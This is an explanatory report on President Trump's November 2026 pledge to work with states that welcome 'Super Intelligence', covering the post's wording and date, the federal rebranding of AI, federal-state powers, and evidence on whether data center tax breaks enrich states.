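# Trump's November 2026 pledge to work with states that embrace "Super Intelligence"

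## The post of November 6, 2026 and its setting

On November 6, 2026, three days after his party lost both houses of Congress, President Donald Trump promised to work with American states that want to grow rich from artificial intelligence (AI). He posted the promise on Truth Social, a social network that his media company runs. He called AI "Super Intelligence" (SI), the name his administration adopted for all AI on September 29 (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Americans were by then arguing over data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, and over how far a state may regulate AI.

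### The text and its date

The post has two sentences and a signature. Porter (2026) reproduced it in full in *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders*, an article for the Daily Beast, an American news site. Trump began, "As President, I am 100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)", and added that he would "work with" the many American states hoping to get "RICH by having them." His second sentence says "They are GOLD" and warns that "only foolish leadership will say 'NO' to the riches they bring!" He signed the post "President DJT".

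The two sentences contain four claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence. The first is Trump's statement that he favors Super Intelligence, and his record in office leaves little doubt about it. The second is a promise to work with willing states, which can be tested by what he does next and what the law allows him to do. The third, that "they" make a state rich, is a factual claim that tax receipts, payrolls and electricity bills can support or contradict. The fourth, that only foolish leaders refuse, is a judgment that depends partly on the third claim but does not follow from it. A governor could accept that a data center would bring in a great deal of tax revenue and still turn it down because nearby households would pay more for power or most voters do not want it.

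In the post, Trump named no program, sum of money, deadline, state or legal instrument. He did not explain what a state must do to count as willing, and he attached no penalty to refusal beyond the insult. Some reporters went further than the post. In *AI data centers*, Kang (2026) told Korea Daily readers that Trump was "pledging full federal support for participating states". "Work with" could mean anything from a phone call to a grant. It is also unclear what "them" refers to, although Kang and several other reporters took it to mean data centers.

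News outlets also disagreed about the day of the post. Porter's article, published at 10:36 a.m. Eastern time on Friday, November 6, dates the post to "early Thursday". Raw Story's *Trump sneers at mass revolt over pet crusade* (2026), published at 7:38 a.m. that Friday, says Trump wrote it that day. The Express Tribune's *Trump declares full support for ‘super intelligence’* (2026), a report by the Turkish agency Anadolu, also says Friday.

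The post's identification number shows that Trump posted the pledge at about 7:01 a.m. Eastern time on Friday, November 6. Truth Social builds these numbers from the time of posting, adding 65,536 for each millisecond. An archive of the president's posts includes one from 2:02 p.m. on November 28 (Trump, 2026). Its number is about 126 trillion higher than the pledge's, a gap of 22 days and seven hours. The date affects how one reads the pledge, because shares in AI companies fell steeply on Thursday. Had Trump posted it early that day, it would have come before the fall.

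### The election and the market

Voters had given the Democrats both houses of Congress on Tuesday, November 3. By December 4 they had won 260 of the 435 House seats, at least 87 more than the Republicans, with two races still open, according to Lee's *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (2026). No party had won as many seats since the Democrats took 267 in 1990. The Senate also changed hands, according to CBS News' *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* (2026). Democrats will hold 54 of its 100 seats and Republicans 44, and the other two senators are independents who caucus with the Democrats.

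Republicans keep control of Congress until the new one meets in January 2027. After that, Trump can still veto bills. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, and the Democrats are well short of both. But Trump can't get an AI bill through without Democratic votes. If neither side gives way, more of the contest will move to federal agencies, the courts and the states.

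Investors reacted on Thursday, November 5. Midway through the trading day, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was down 9%, its rival Advanced Micro Devices was down 15%, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity, was down 12%, according to a Reuters dispatch in The Korea Times, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). By the close, the Nasdaq, a share index heavy with technology companies, had lost nearly 5.5%, its worst day in 19 months. The 5.5% figure comes from 이 (2026), a correspondent for the South Korean agency News1, in *트럼프 "초지능은 황금. 100% 지지"…민주發 AI 규제론 견제*.

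Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, linked the selloff directly to the election, writing in Fortune that voters had "overwhelmingly rejected data centers" two days earlier. That is a strong reading of an election that filled hundreds of offices, though voters in several places did approve limits on data centers. Investors did fear that construction would be paused. UBS analysts estimated that pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data center capacity they expected the United States to add in 2028, The Korea Times reported. But the same article also describes worries that the vote had not created, about how companies would finance their building and whether AI spending would ever pay off.

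In a post on Thursday evening, which Porter quotes, Trump blamed the market's fall on the election results alone. He wrote that the market had suffered "one of the Worst Days in History" and that Americans' retirement accounts had dropped as a consequence. "Remember, it wasn't Republicans, it was Dumocrats," he added. The historical comparison is far off, since the Nasdaq lost more than 12% in a single day in March 2020. His explanation of the fall is better founded, though incomplete. The pledge to the states followed about thirteen hours later and rests on a similar idea, that resistance to AI costs ordinary people money.

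### Responses to the post

Few people seem to have responded directly to the post. No governor appears to have replied publicly, and the reports by Porter, Raw Story, Anadolu and Kang quote no company or campaign group reacting to it. Porter quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who expects "a tsunami of new rules and oversight", but his remark comes from a New York Times article of November 4, two days before the post.

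The closest thing to a White House response is a statement by spokesperson Liz Huston, reported in *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (Previty, 2026), an article for the celebrity news site RadarOnline. Huston defended the new name, calling the United States "the world leader in Super Intelligence" and arguing that the government should use a name that fits the technology's promise. She added nothing about what the president would do for a willing state.

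One likely reason for the quiet is that Trump had made the same case before, and some governors had already responded. In July New York became the first state to freeze the construction of large data centers. Trump demanded a day later that it reverse course, and Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, refused within hours (Stan, 2026, *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’*). In August he predicted that communities opposing data centers would end up "Backwards and Poor", according to a report for the news site NOTUS (Herrington, 2026, *Trump Says Communities That Oppose Data Centers Will End Up*). He also warned them against killing "the Golden Goose". *Let data reign* (Basu, 2026) describes that phrase as part of a wider campaign by Trump and AI investors to rescue the industry's building plans.

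Not all Republicans agreed with him. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who lost his bid for reelection on November 3, said in August that data centers "got the backlash they deserve", according to TechRadar's *Trump warns communities opposed to data centers are “making a mistake”*. The November post is somewhat milder than Trump's August statements. He opens it with an offer of cooperation and scorns leaders, whereas his earlier warnings were about whole communities.

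Reporters disagreed about the post's subject. Kang understood it as a call to build data centers faster. 이, at News1, took it as a move to counter the Democrats' calls for AI regulation. Raw Story mentioned both, noting that in 2025 Trump had signed one executive order to speed up permits for data centers and another to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules. The post can be read either way, and the two readings have quite different legal consequences.

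### Data centers and the division of powers

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses servers, which are computers without screens or keyboards. The servers are stacked in racks, and they store data and do calculations for people elsewhere. Banks and websites have relied on data centers for decades, but AI has made them much larger. To train an AI model, a developer runs thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months, then needs more chips to answer users. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a site needs powerful cooling, which often consumes water. It also needs a high-capacity connection to the power grid, and the largest sites draw as much power as a city.

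A data center can be a thousand miles from its users, so companies can choose among states for cheap land and electricity, quick approvals and low taxes. This gives states a reason to compete for them. It also means that people everywhere can benefit from the AI model, while only those near the data center live with its noise, new power lines and demand for water.

The US Constitution gives the federal government only certain powers, but they are broad. Congress may regulate commerce between states, raise taxes, spend money and manage federal land. The states keep the rest, including a general power to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents. Land-use rules rest on this power. Cities and counties have whatever authority their state gives them. Most states have given them authority over zoning, the rules on what an owner may build where, and a state legislature can usually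 limit that authority or take it back.

A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress may also offer states money in return for meeting certain conditions. But since 1992 the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not order a state to pass a law, and the Court later added that Congress may not force state officials to run a federal program.

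A president has less power than Congress here. A statute is a law that both houses pass and the president signs, or that Congress enacts over a veto. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the officials who work under him. He can use one to direct how an agency uses its existing authority, such as which permits it processes first or which lawsuits it brings. He cannot use one to create new authority or appropriate money, and the next president can revoke it. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952, when it ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by order because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him that power.

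Suppose a company wants to build a data center on farmland and needs both a county's consent to rezone the land and a federal permit to fill a wetland. The president can direct federal officials to handle the wetland permit quickly, within the limits of the statute that requires it, but he cannot decide the rezoning for the county board. A post on Truth Social does even less than an executive order, since it assigns no task to any agency and cites no legal authority. Officials may learn from it what the president wants, but someone still has to turn that into a decision the law permits.

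### Two separate disputes

The post could bear on two disputes over AI between Washington and the states. One is about where companies may build data centers and on what terms. It involves zoning, permits, power and water, and states, localities and electric utility regulators make most of the decisions. New York's freeze is part of this dispute, as is Trump's July 2025 order on data center permits, which covers only federal approvals.

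The other dispute concerns state laws that regulate how companies develop, sell or use AI systems. These laws apply to a company's conduct or product, regardless of where the servers are. Trump's main instrument against the state AI laws that his administration considers onerous is Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025. The order cannot cancel a state law, because that requires a court ruling or an act of Congress.

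Settling the dispute over data centers would do little to settle the one over AI regulation. New York's freeze on large data centers does not stop New Yorkers from using AI models that run on servers in Virginia. The state's RAISE Act, which Hochul signed in December 2025, sets safety duties for developers of the most powerful models, including those that train them in other states. Texas became a center of the building boom but also passed an AI statute, which since January 2026 has banned systems that a developer designs to encourage self-harm. A state can be willing in one dispute and defiant in the other, and Trump did not indicate which kind of willingness he had in mind.

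The word "moratorium", meaning a temporary ban, can cause confusion because people use it in both disputes. In the siting dispute, states and localities impose moratoriums on new data centers, and Trump objects. In the dispute over AI laws, the proposed moratorium is a federal one that would stop states from enforcing their own rules, and the states object. Trump's order treats the two subjects separately, directing his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws but to leave state rules on data center infrastructure largely out of the draft.

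## What "Super Intelligence" and "them" refer to

Trump's post could concern the dispute over data centers or the one over AI regulation, depending on what he meant by "Super Intelligence" and "them". "Super Intelligence" has an official definition, which is very different from the one AI researchers use. Readers can infer the meaning of "them" only from the rest of the post and Trump's earlier statements.

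### Superintelligence in the technical sense

Researchers use "superintelligence", which they usually write as one lower-case word, for an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good had already described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, Good reasoned that this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still.

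To count as a superintelligence, a system must far outperform people across a wide range of tasks. A chess program that beats every human player doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. Neither would a system that only matched a competent professional at every task.

The term usually refers to something hypothetical, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* in Newsweek. But some companies are trying to build it, and in 2025 Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. People who use the word this way often see superintelligence as a danger as well as a goal. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

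### How the administration renamed AI

*Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump asked his followers on Truth Social to choose a new name for AI from "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence. A few days later, in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on September 22, he called the technology "super intelligence", which was not one of the options, and complained that "artificial" makes it "sound fake".

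Trump told the delegates that US documents, "and hopefully the world's", would switch to this "much more accurate term", according to Stan's article for the technology site The Next Web, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026). Stan could not find an official transcript that day and warned that news outlets' versions of the speech differed in places. Kovac reported that in the same speech Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and said he would not stifle something that would be bigger than the industrial revolution.

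A week later, on September 29, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). He signed it after a White House summit with technology executives, who signed a separate accord on SI, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

The law firm Wiley told its clients in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, to the "maximum extent permitted by law". Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their old wording, so "artificial intelligence" remains the legal term wherever Congress has used it.

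Trump took his definition of SI from a federal statute, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which uses it to define artificial intelligence. It covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect real or virtual environments. The system does not have to be better than a person at anything, so a spam filter or a program that recommends films would seem to qualify. Wiley points out that the order changed the government's terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers.

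The definition may change. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), Trump told his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft a new legal definition within 60 days. The deadline was November 28, and Congress would have to pass any new statutory definition. The borrowed definition was in force when Trump posted his pledge to the states on November 6, and Giella was still citing it a month later.

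Trump's statements have gone well beyond the order. On October 8 he wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY" (De La Garza, 2026, *Trump declares new 'enemy' of the White House*). On October 27 he asked when The Wall Street Journal would adopt the new name, and promised that "in short order" his administration would be "officially BANNING" the old one. The ban would apply to "all relevant documents, and everything else", according to the text Previty quotes.

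Much of that promise repeated his order four weeks earlier that agencies drop "AI" from their new documents. The First Amendment protects a newspaper's choice of words, so he can't control much of the "everything else." On November 28 Trump seemed to accept this, writing that it was "OK" for Fox News and the Journal to keep saying AI because the new name would win anyway. But the same day he attacked a Fox News anchor for refusing to use his term and threatened to have his administration enforce it, according to Raw Story's *Trump derided as 'delusional' after bonkers threat stupefies onlookers* (2026).

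### The case for the name and the objections to it

In the order, which Giella quotes at length, Trump argued that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence. He wrote that frontier systems, the most capable ones, do more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence and also "amplify human ingenuity" in science, medicine and nearly every other field. His complaint about the term is reasonable, since it dates from a 1955 research proposal and "artificial" can suggest a poor imitation. But his argument is about frontier systems, while the definition also covers software as simple as an email filter.

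The most common objection is that "superintelligence" already had a technical meaning, machines that far surpass people. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) raised this objection even before Trump signed the order. The overlap can cause confusion. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. That ban would cover machines that far surpass people if the word is read in its technical sense, but all AI, including email filters, if it is read in the administration's.

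Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would not adopt the new usage and that from 2027 its members would use "SI" only for a frontier language model at or near superintelligence. California Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, had ordered state agencies on September 30 to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it.

Wiley warns that federal terms could diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance programs. A company that deals with both the federal government and California may already need two names for one product. Giella found that federal agencies are inconsistent too. The State Department calls Pax Silica, its program to strengthen the AI supply chain, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but uses "AI" four times later on the same web page. When the Energy Department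 announced awards to advance Super Intelligence, half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

Other critics think the argument over the name misses the point. Stan cites Lance Ulanoff of TechRadar, who argued that Trump's real message at the United Nations was that he does not want the technology regulated at home or abroad. That reading fits the speech, in which Trump both announced the new name and rejected global controls.

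### Whether the post endorses building superintelligence

In the November post, Trump probably used "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. He capitalized the term, wrote it as two words and added the abbreviation "SI", as he did in his order, where it means AI of any kind. The rest of the post is about states getting rich. A reader who knew only the technical sense could be alarmed by the opening, which would mean that the president was "100% in favor" of machines that outperform people at almost everything. No news outlet appears to have read it that way. Raw Story took the post to be about AI infrastructure, and Previty took it to be about AI development in general.

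Trump has occasionally hinted that the technology could become too powerful. At the United Nations he said "we have to be careful", and on December 4 he remarked that "sometimes it might be too super", according to Giella. He did not say in either remark where he would set a limit, and the post does not rule out superintelligence. Companies that want to build it need large data centers to train their models, so Trump can help them considerably by urging states to welcome more AI, even if he never endorses their goal.

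### What "them" could mean

Trump promised to work with states that want to become rich "by having them". The only plural noun before "them" in the sentence is "States", which makes no sense as its referent. "Super Intelligence" is singular, and Trump usually treats it that way. On November 28, for example, he wrote, "It's SUPER, not Artificial!" So he probably had another noun in mind and left it out. The most likely candidates are data centers, AI companies and AI systems.

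Data centers fit best, because Trump had spent months telling communities they would get rich by accepting them. On July 23 he spoke at the Environmental Protection Agency, where governors and electricity companies were joining the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise to shield households from higher power bills. According to *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026), an Associated Press report, he asked the governors and executives to win over the public. "You have to convince your community," he told them. "You can't fight it. You have to go with it." He added that if they did not take the money, somebody else would.

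Boak and Daly also report that Trump said the cities and towns that have data centers will be "rich". This is very close to the November post, but only "rich" is a direct quotation, and "have them" is the reporters' phrasing. Trump's pronouns are also not a very reliable guide to what he means, since in the July remarks he called the building of data centers "it".

He made the same case in August, when he told the news outlet Punchbowl that a pause on new projects in Texas was a "mistake" and that when a community wants a data center, "a lot of money is going to come into that community". On August 31 he wrote that communities should refuse data centers only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor". Those that wanted to be "successful and rich", with lower taxes and plenty of jobs, should "let Data Reign". *'Let Data Reign'* (Chang, 2026), an ABC News report, quotes both statements.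 Asked about the post that day, Vice President JD Vance said it concerned the economics of data centers and that companies building them should supply their own power.

In both the August 31 post and the November one, Trump promised wealth to those who accept and scorned those who refuse. He warned in August against killing "the Golden Goose" and wrote in November that "they are GOLD". In late September, around the time he renamed AI, he still described data centers as a source of local income. He suggested that the companies building them pay bonuses to teachers and dividends to residents, according to *Trump pitches dividends from AI data centres* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS.

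Trump's use of "Data Centers" in August counts against this reading, because he could have used the phrase again in November. He may have avoided it because voters had just punished his party, in part over data centers, or he may have been careless.

"Them" could also refer to AI companies, which can benefit a state through income taxes and well-paid jobs. But Trump's promises of local wealth in July, August and September were about data centers, not company headquarters. Few governors turn away a company's head office, so it is also unclear who would be saying "NO". California hosts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, but has still passed a safety law for developers of the most powerful models. If Trump meant companies, his offer would have more to do with taxes and the business climate, and he might count strict AI laws as a refusal. Yet such laws often apply to any company that does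 business in the state, so a state can regulate AI companies without hosting any.

The last possibility is that Trump switched from the singular "Super Intelligence" to the plural "super intelligences", meaning AI systems in general. Previty understood him to be offering help to states that want to expand the technology, and in the summary above Porter's article he praises the riches "brought by AI". This reading stays closest to the words of the post, but "having" is an odd verb for it. People in every state already use AI systems, most of which run on servers elsewhere. A state could say no to them only by restricting their development, sale or use, so the post would be aimed directly at state AI laws.

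The meaning of "them" matters a good deal for a state like New York, which has both a freeze on large data centers and an AI safety law. If "them" means AI systems, the safety law might be enough to put New York among the states Trump considers foolish. If it means data centers, as Trump's earlier statements strongly suggest, his complaint is with the freeze. The pledge would then concern where data centers are built and would not directly cover state AI laws. A governor who welcomed every proposed data center could keep all the state's AI rules and still be someone Trump had promised to work with.

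## Whether data centers make a state rich

Assuming that Trump meant data centers, his claim that they make a state rich could refer to the state government's revenue, local revenue (for counties, cities and school districts), residents' jobs and wages, or what households have left after paying their bills. The evidence is strongest for local revenue, and a few counties have done extremely well. The gains for a whole state are much smaller, and some states may be losing money on the tax breaks they offer.

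Much of the evidence comes from Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers and publishes unusually detailed figures about them. The fullest study is *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state legislature's audit body, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC). JLARC staff updated part of that work in November 2026.

### The case for accepting them

Trump has offered few figures, but others have argued in more detail that data centers enrich a state. A data center is full of expensive equipment and has very few employees, so it can pay a lot of property tax while adding few children to the schools or cars to the roads. Building one employs electricians, plumbers and welders for a year or more. If its owner also builds a power plant, other customers could use any surplus electricity.

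The investor Gavin Baker, whose argument Basu summarizes, adds that the property tax data centers pay may exceed the sales tax that states waive. He points to Quincy, Washington, where data centers make up more than half of the local property tax base.

### Local revenue

Virginia's local governments tax data centers mainly by taxing the land and building as real estate and the equipment inside as business personal property. The equipment tax can bring in a lot because the servers usually cost far more than the building. The servers' taxable value falls each year, but companies typically replace them about every five years, and the new ones start at full value.

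Loudoun County, in the suburbs of Washington, has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. They supplied 31% of its local tax revenue in fiscal 2023, according to JLARC. The county expects $1.3 billion from them this year, according to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026). That is nearly $3,000 for each of its roughly 440,000 residents. Loudoun has used the money to lower its real estate tax rate and build up reserves. Mecklenburg, a rural county that attracted Microsoft, has used its data center revenue to build schools.

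These counties don't have to spend much of the money on the data centers. Local officials told JLARC that the industry uses few public services. A typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, or one for every 5,000 square feet, while some distribution centers have one for every 650. A new housing development or factory would bring many more people who need roads and schools.

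Loudoun is exceptional, though. Neighboring Prince William County has Virginia's second-largest market, but data centers supplied only 7% of its tax revenue in fiscal 2023, and in one of the five localities with mature markets the share was below 1%. Part of the difference is due to size and much of the rest to tax rates, because some counties have cut their rates on computer equipment to attract the industry. JLARC calculated that one Virginia county would collect $10.8 million over five years from a data center with $150 million of taxable equipment, while another would collect only $0.4 million.

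School districts can lose money in the same way. A watchdog group estimates that data center tax breaks could cost Georgia's schools hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Georgia’s building boom for data centers comes with a cost for schools* (Jacobson, 2026). Some technology companies reply that they look for ways to support students, but a school board can't plan a budget around donations. A better argument for the tax breaks is that they cost a district nothing if the data center would otherwise have gone somewhere else. Some places also fail to collect what companies owe. Critics accuse Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, of undervaluing data centers, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's series *Data Surge* (2026).

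A county can also come to depend on the money. One Virginia county now draws about 40% of its general fund from data centers, according to Planetizen's *Data centers can bring in millions in tax revenue*. If companies stop building or keep their servers longer, the taxable value of the equipment falls and the county must cut services or raise other taxes. Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) reports that Loudoun is already preparing for slower growth. Loudoun and Prince William have sensibly built up reserves, but these would only soften a long decline.

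The largest recent forecast is for Texas, where the consulting firm TXP estimates that data centers already operating will pay $2.3 billion in local property tax in 2027, and that projects under construction will raise the total to $5.1 billion in 2028. Trapnell's *How Data Centers Could Deliver $5 Billion Windfall for Texans by 2028* (2026) reports that about three quarters of the 2027 sum would go to school districts. If companies also completed one sixth of the projects they are planning, the total would reach about $10.3 billion. A business group that promotes digital infrastructure commissioned the study, and all but the 2027 figure depend on buildings that don't exist yet. Cobler's *Study* (2026), a Texas Tribune article on the same research, cites economists who think the money could pay for more social services or reduce other people's property tax. The companies would still keep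 billions of dollars in tax breaks.

Even $5.1 billion is only about $160 per Texan, a small fraction of what Loudoun collects per resident. Schools may not have much more to spend, because Texas generally gives less state aid to a district that collects more property tax. Much of the schools' share would therefore save the state money.

Montana is a simpler case because it has no general sales tax to waive. University of Montana economists estimate that a data center drawing 1,000 megawatts, slightly more than Virginia's largest nuclear reactor produces, would pay up to $47 million a year in property tax, according to MATR's *A Montana Data Center Could Generate $47 Million in Annual Taxes* (2026). That would be a large sum for a small rural county, but it comes to only about $40 per Montana resident.

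Many of the places that most need the money will struggle to attract a data center. Developers look for large, flat sites close to high-voltage lines, and JLARC found that much of southwest Virginia has neither. In 2020 the state lowered the requirements for its tax break in distressed areas, but very few data centers qualified after that. AI may improve these areas' chances, since a data center that trains models doesn't need to be near its users.

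### State revenue

State governments usually rely on income and sales taxes, and a data center brings in less of both than one might expect. Its few employees pay little income tax in total. Sales tax on its equipment would raise a lot of money, but most states waive it. This exemption is the most common incentive that states offer data centers. In 2024 JLARC counted 34 states with such an exemption and four others with no sales tax.

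The exemptions have cost far more than legislators expected. Ten states together waived about $3.1 billion a year, according to a report by Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies and wants to end these ones (described in Bloomberg's *State Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks Top $3 Billion Annually*, 2025). Texas had forecast that its exemption would cost $130 million in 2025, but it cost more than $1 billion. In Illinois, the annual cost rose from $10 million to $370 million over the program's first four years, according to Bloomberg Tax. The number of exempt projects there grew from six in 2020 to 27 by 2024, according to Fortune (2026).

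Nobody can give a reliable national total for the revenue states lose to data center tax breaks. Good Jobs First found that 14 states do not disclose their losses, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026). Estimates can also differ widely. Bloomberg Tax put the cost in Georgia at $625 million this year, while AutoInformed, citing a later Good Jobs First report, gives a state projection of $2.5 billion for fiscal 2026.

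Supporters of the exemption object to calling any of this a loss. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that exempting servers is ordinary tax treatment, since states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax. The practice makes economic sense because a sales tax is supposed to fall on the final consumer. If a business pays it on machinery and passes the cost on, the customer pays sales tax on a price that already includes it.

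Virginia's exemption looks less ordinary. To qualify, a data center must normally invest $150 million, create 50 well-paid jobs and sign an agreement with the state's economic development agency. Five companies received 82% of the benefit in 2023, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia policy group. Dropping the conditions and exempting everyone might be fairer or more efficient, but it wouldn't put money in the state treasury, which is what matters if "rich" refers to state revenue.

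Two Virginia estimates of the effect on revenue seem to contradict each other. In November 2026 JLARC's staff estimated that the data center tax exemption returned 22 cents in state tax for every dollar companies saved, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). From fiscal 2021 through 2025, companies saved an average of $811.5 million a year, and the business activity the exemption attracted brought in $179.4 million a year. In 2024 JLARC had put the return at 48 cents, slightly better than the 41 cents it calculated for the average Virginia incentive.

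The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (January 2026) is far more favorable. Companies saved $3.23 billion in fiscal 2024 and 2025, and the department expects their investments to bring in $5.35 billion over five years, about $1.70 for every dollar waived. The companies supplied the underlying figures, and the state did not check them independently.

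The department's figure is higher mainly because it includes local taxes, which JLARC's 22 cents excludes. Of the $5.35 billion, $3.63 billion would go to local governments. The remaining $1.72 billion in state taxes comes to 53 cents for every dollar waived. The department also counts taxes from jobs that already existed, because it assumes some data centers would close if they had to pay tax on replacement equipment.

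Both agencies count the whole exemption as a cost when they calculate these returns. But a state loses tax only on equipment that a company would have bought there anyway. If a company would have built in Ohio without the exemption, Virginia would never have collected the tax. Whether the exemption pays therefore depends on how many data centers it attracts.

### An illustrative example

Suppose a company plans a $10 billion campus, including $7 billion of equipment. The state waives its 6% sales tax on the equipment, giving up $420 million. The finished campus has 200 permanent employees, so the exemption costs $2.1 million per permanent job. These numbers are invented but within a realistic range.

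The state has given up $420 million only if the company would have come without the exemption. Let *E* be the value of the exemption, *R* the other taxes the state gains from the campus, such as income tax on wages, minus the cost of state services, and *p* the probability that the campus would have gone elsewhere without the exemption.

If the state offers the exemption, it collects *R*. If it doesn't, it collects nothing with probability *p*, and *R* + *E* with probability 1 − *p*. On average, then, the exemption pays when

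*R* > (1 − *p*)(*R* + *E*), which simplifies to *pR* > (1 − *p*)*E*.

The left side of the simplified version is the expected revenue from attracting a campus that would have gone elsewhere. The right side is the expected loss from giving a tax break to a company that would have come anyway. They are equal when *p* = *E*/(*R* + *E*).

If *R* is $140 million, the state breaks even when the chance that the company would otherwise go elsewhere is 420/560, or 75%. It should offer the exemption only if it believes the chance is higher than that.

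Suppose the county would collect $280 million in property tax from the campus over the same period, after its own costs, and, unlike the state, receives no share of the sales tax. The exemption costs the county nothing and may bring it a campus it would not otherwise have had, so the county gains *p* times $280 million on average. The table shows the average effect of offering the exemption, compared with not offering it.

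| Chance that the campus would have gone elsewhere | State | County | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −$280 million | +$70 million | −$210 million |
| 50% | −$140 million | +$140 million | $0 |
| 75% | $0 | +$210 million | +$210 million |
| 90% | +$84 million | +$252 million | +$336 million |

At 50%, the exemption in effect moves $140 million from taxpayers across the state to a single county. County officials therefore have good reason to support an exemption even if the state as a whole loses money on it. In practice, the county often gives up some revenue too, because localities often receive a small part of the sales tax. In Virginia, they get one percentage point and the state gets 4.3.

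The same formula helps to interpret the Virginia figures. In 2019 JLARC estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have happened in Virginia without it, and the tax department still uses that number. If JLARC's latest estimate also uses 90%, *R* is about $199 million a year, and the exemption breaks even if about 80% of the investment depends on it. Virginia's treasury would then gain roughly $98 million a year, even with a return of 22 cents on the dollar. If the true share were 50%, the treasury would lose about $306 million a year.

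Some evidence supports a high number. Data center companies told JLARC that the exemption was a key consideration, and most of the states Virginia competes with have one too. The two major markets without an exemption or its equivalent, in California and northern New Jersey, are small given how close they are to Silicon Valley and New York's banks.

But companies that benefit from a tax break have a reason to exaggerate its importance, and JLARC acknowledges that nobody can determine its effect precisely. The tax break initially saves about $9 million to $15.5 million, or around 4% to 5%, on a building that costs $250 million to $325 million to construct and equip. That could decide between two otherwise similar sites, but it seems unlikely to outweigh a long wait for power. Northern Virginia also has an excellent fiber network and many customers nearby.

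Data centers that already exist can't easily leave. According to The Commonwealth Institute, the Virginia Senate's proposal to end the exemption from 2027 was expected to raise more than $1.9 billion in state and local revenue over two years. That forecast makes sense only if most companies would stay and pay the tax, at least for a while. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that 90% of the investment would disappear, unless companies took several years to move it.

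### Jobs and wages

Data centers create many construction jobs and few permanent ones. Industry representatives told JLARC that about 1,500 people work on a typical building at the height of construction, which usually takes 12 to 18 months. About 50 work there afterward, roughly half of them contractors such as electricians and security guards. A campus with several buildings can keep construction crews busy for five years or more.

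Researchers at the University of Virginia's Weldon Cooper Center estimated for JLARC that the industry supported 74,000 jobs a year across Virginia, based on spending in fiscal 2021 through 2023. Of those, 59,000 came from building and equipping data centers and 15,000 from running them. The industry accounted for just over 1% of the state's employment and of its economic output. Because most of the jobs come from building, Virginia would have to keep adding data centers at the same pace to keep the jobs it has.

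The investment figures that politicians quote can therefore be misleading. About 68% of the industry's capital spending in Virginia goes to computers and other equipment, most of which comes from outside the state. Construction, where most of the money probably stays in Virginia, accounts for about 20%. In fiscal 2024 and 2025, companies invested $80.6 billion and reported 2,807 new permanent jobs, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation. The state and its localities waived about $1.15 million in sales tax for each new job.

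Business groups give much larger job numbers. One mid-sized data center supports 5,200 jobs and generates nearly $700 million in economic output, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *One Mid-Sized Data Center Can Generate Nearly $700 Million in Economic Output* (2026). That job total is too large to be the building's permanent staff alone, so it must include jobs the data center supports elsewhere in the economy.

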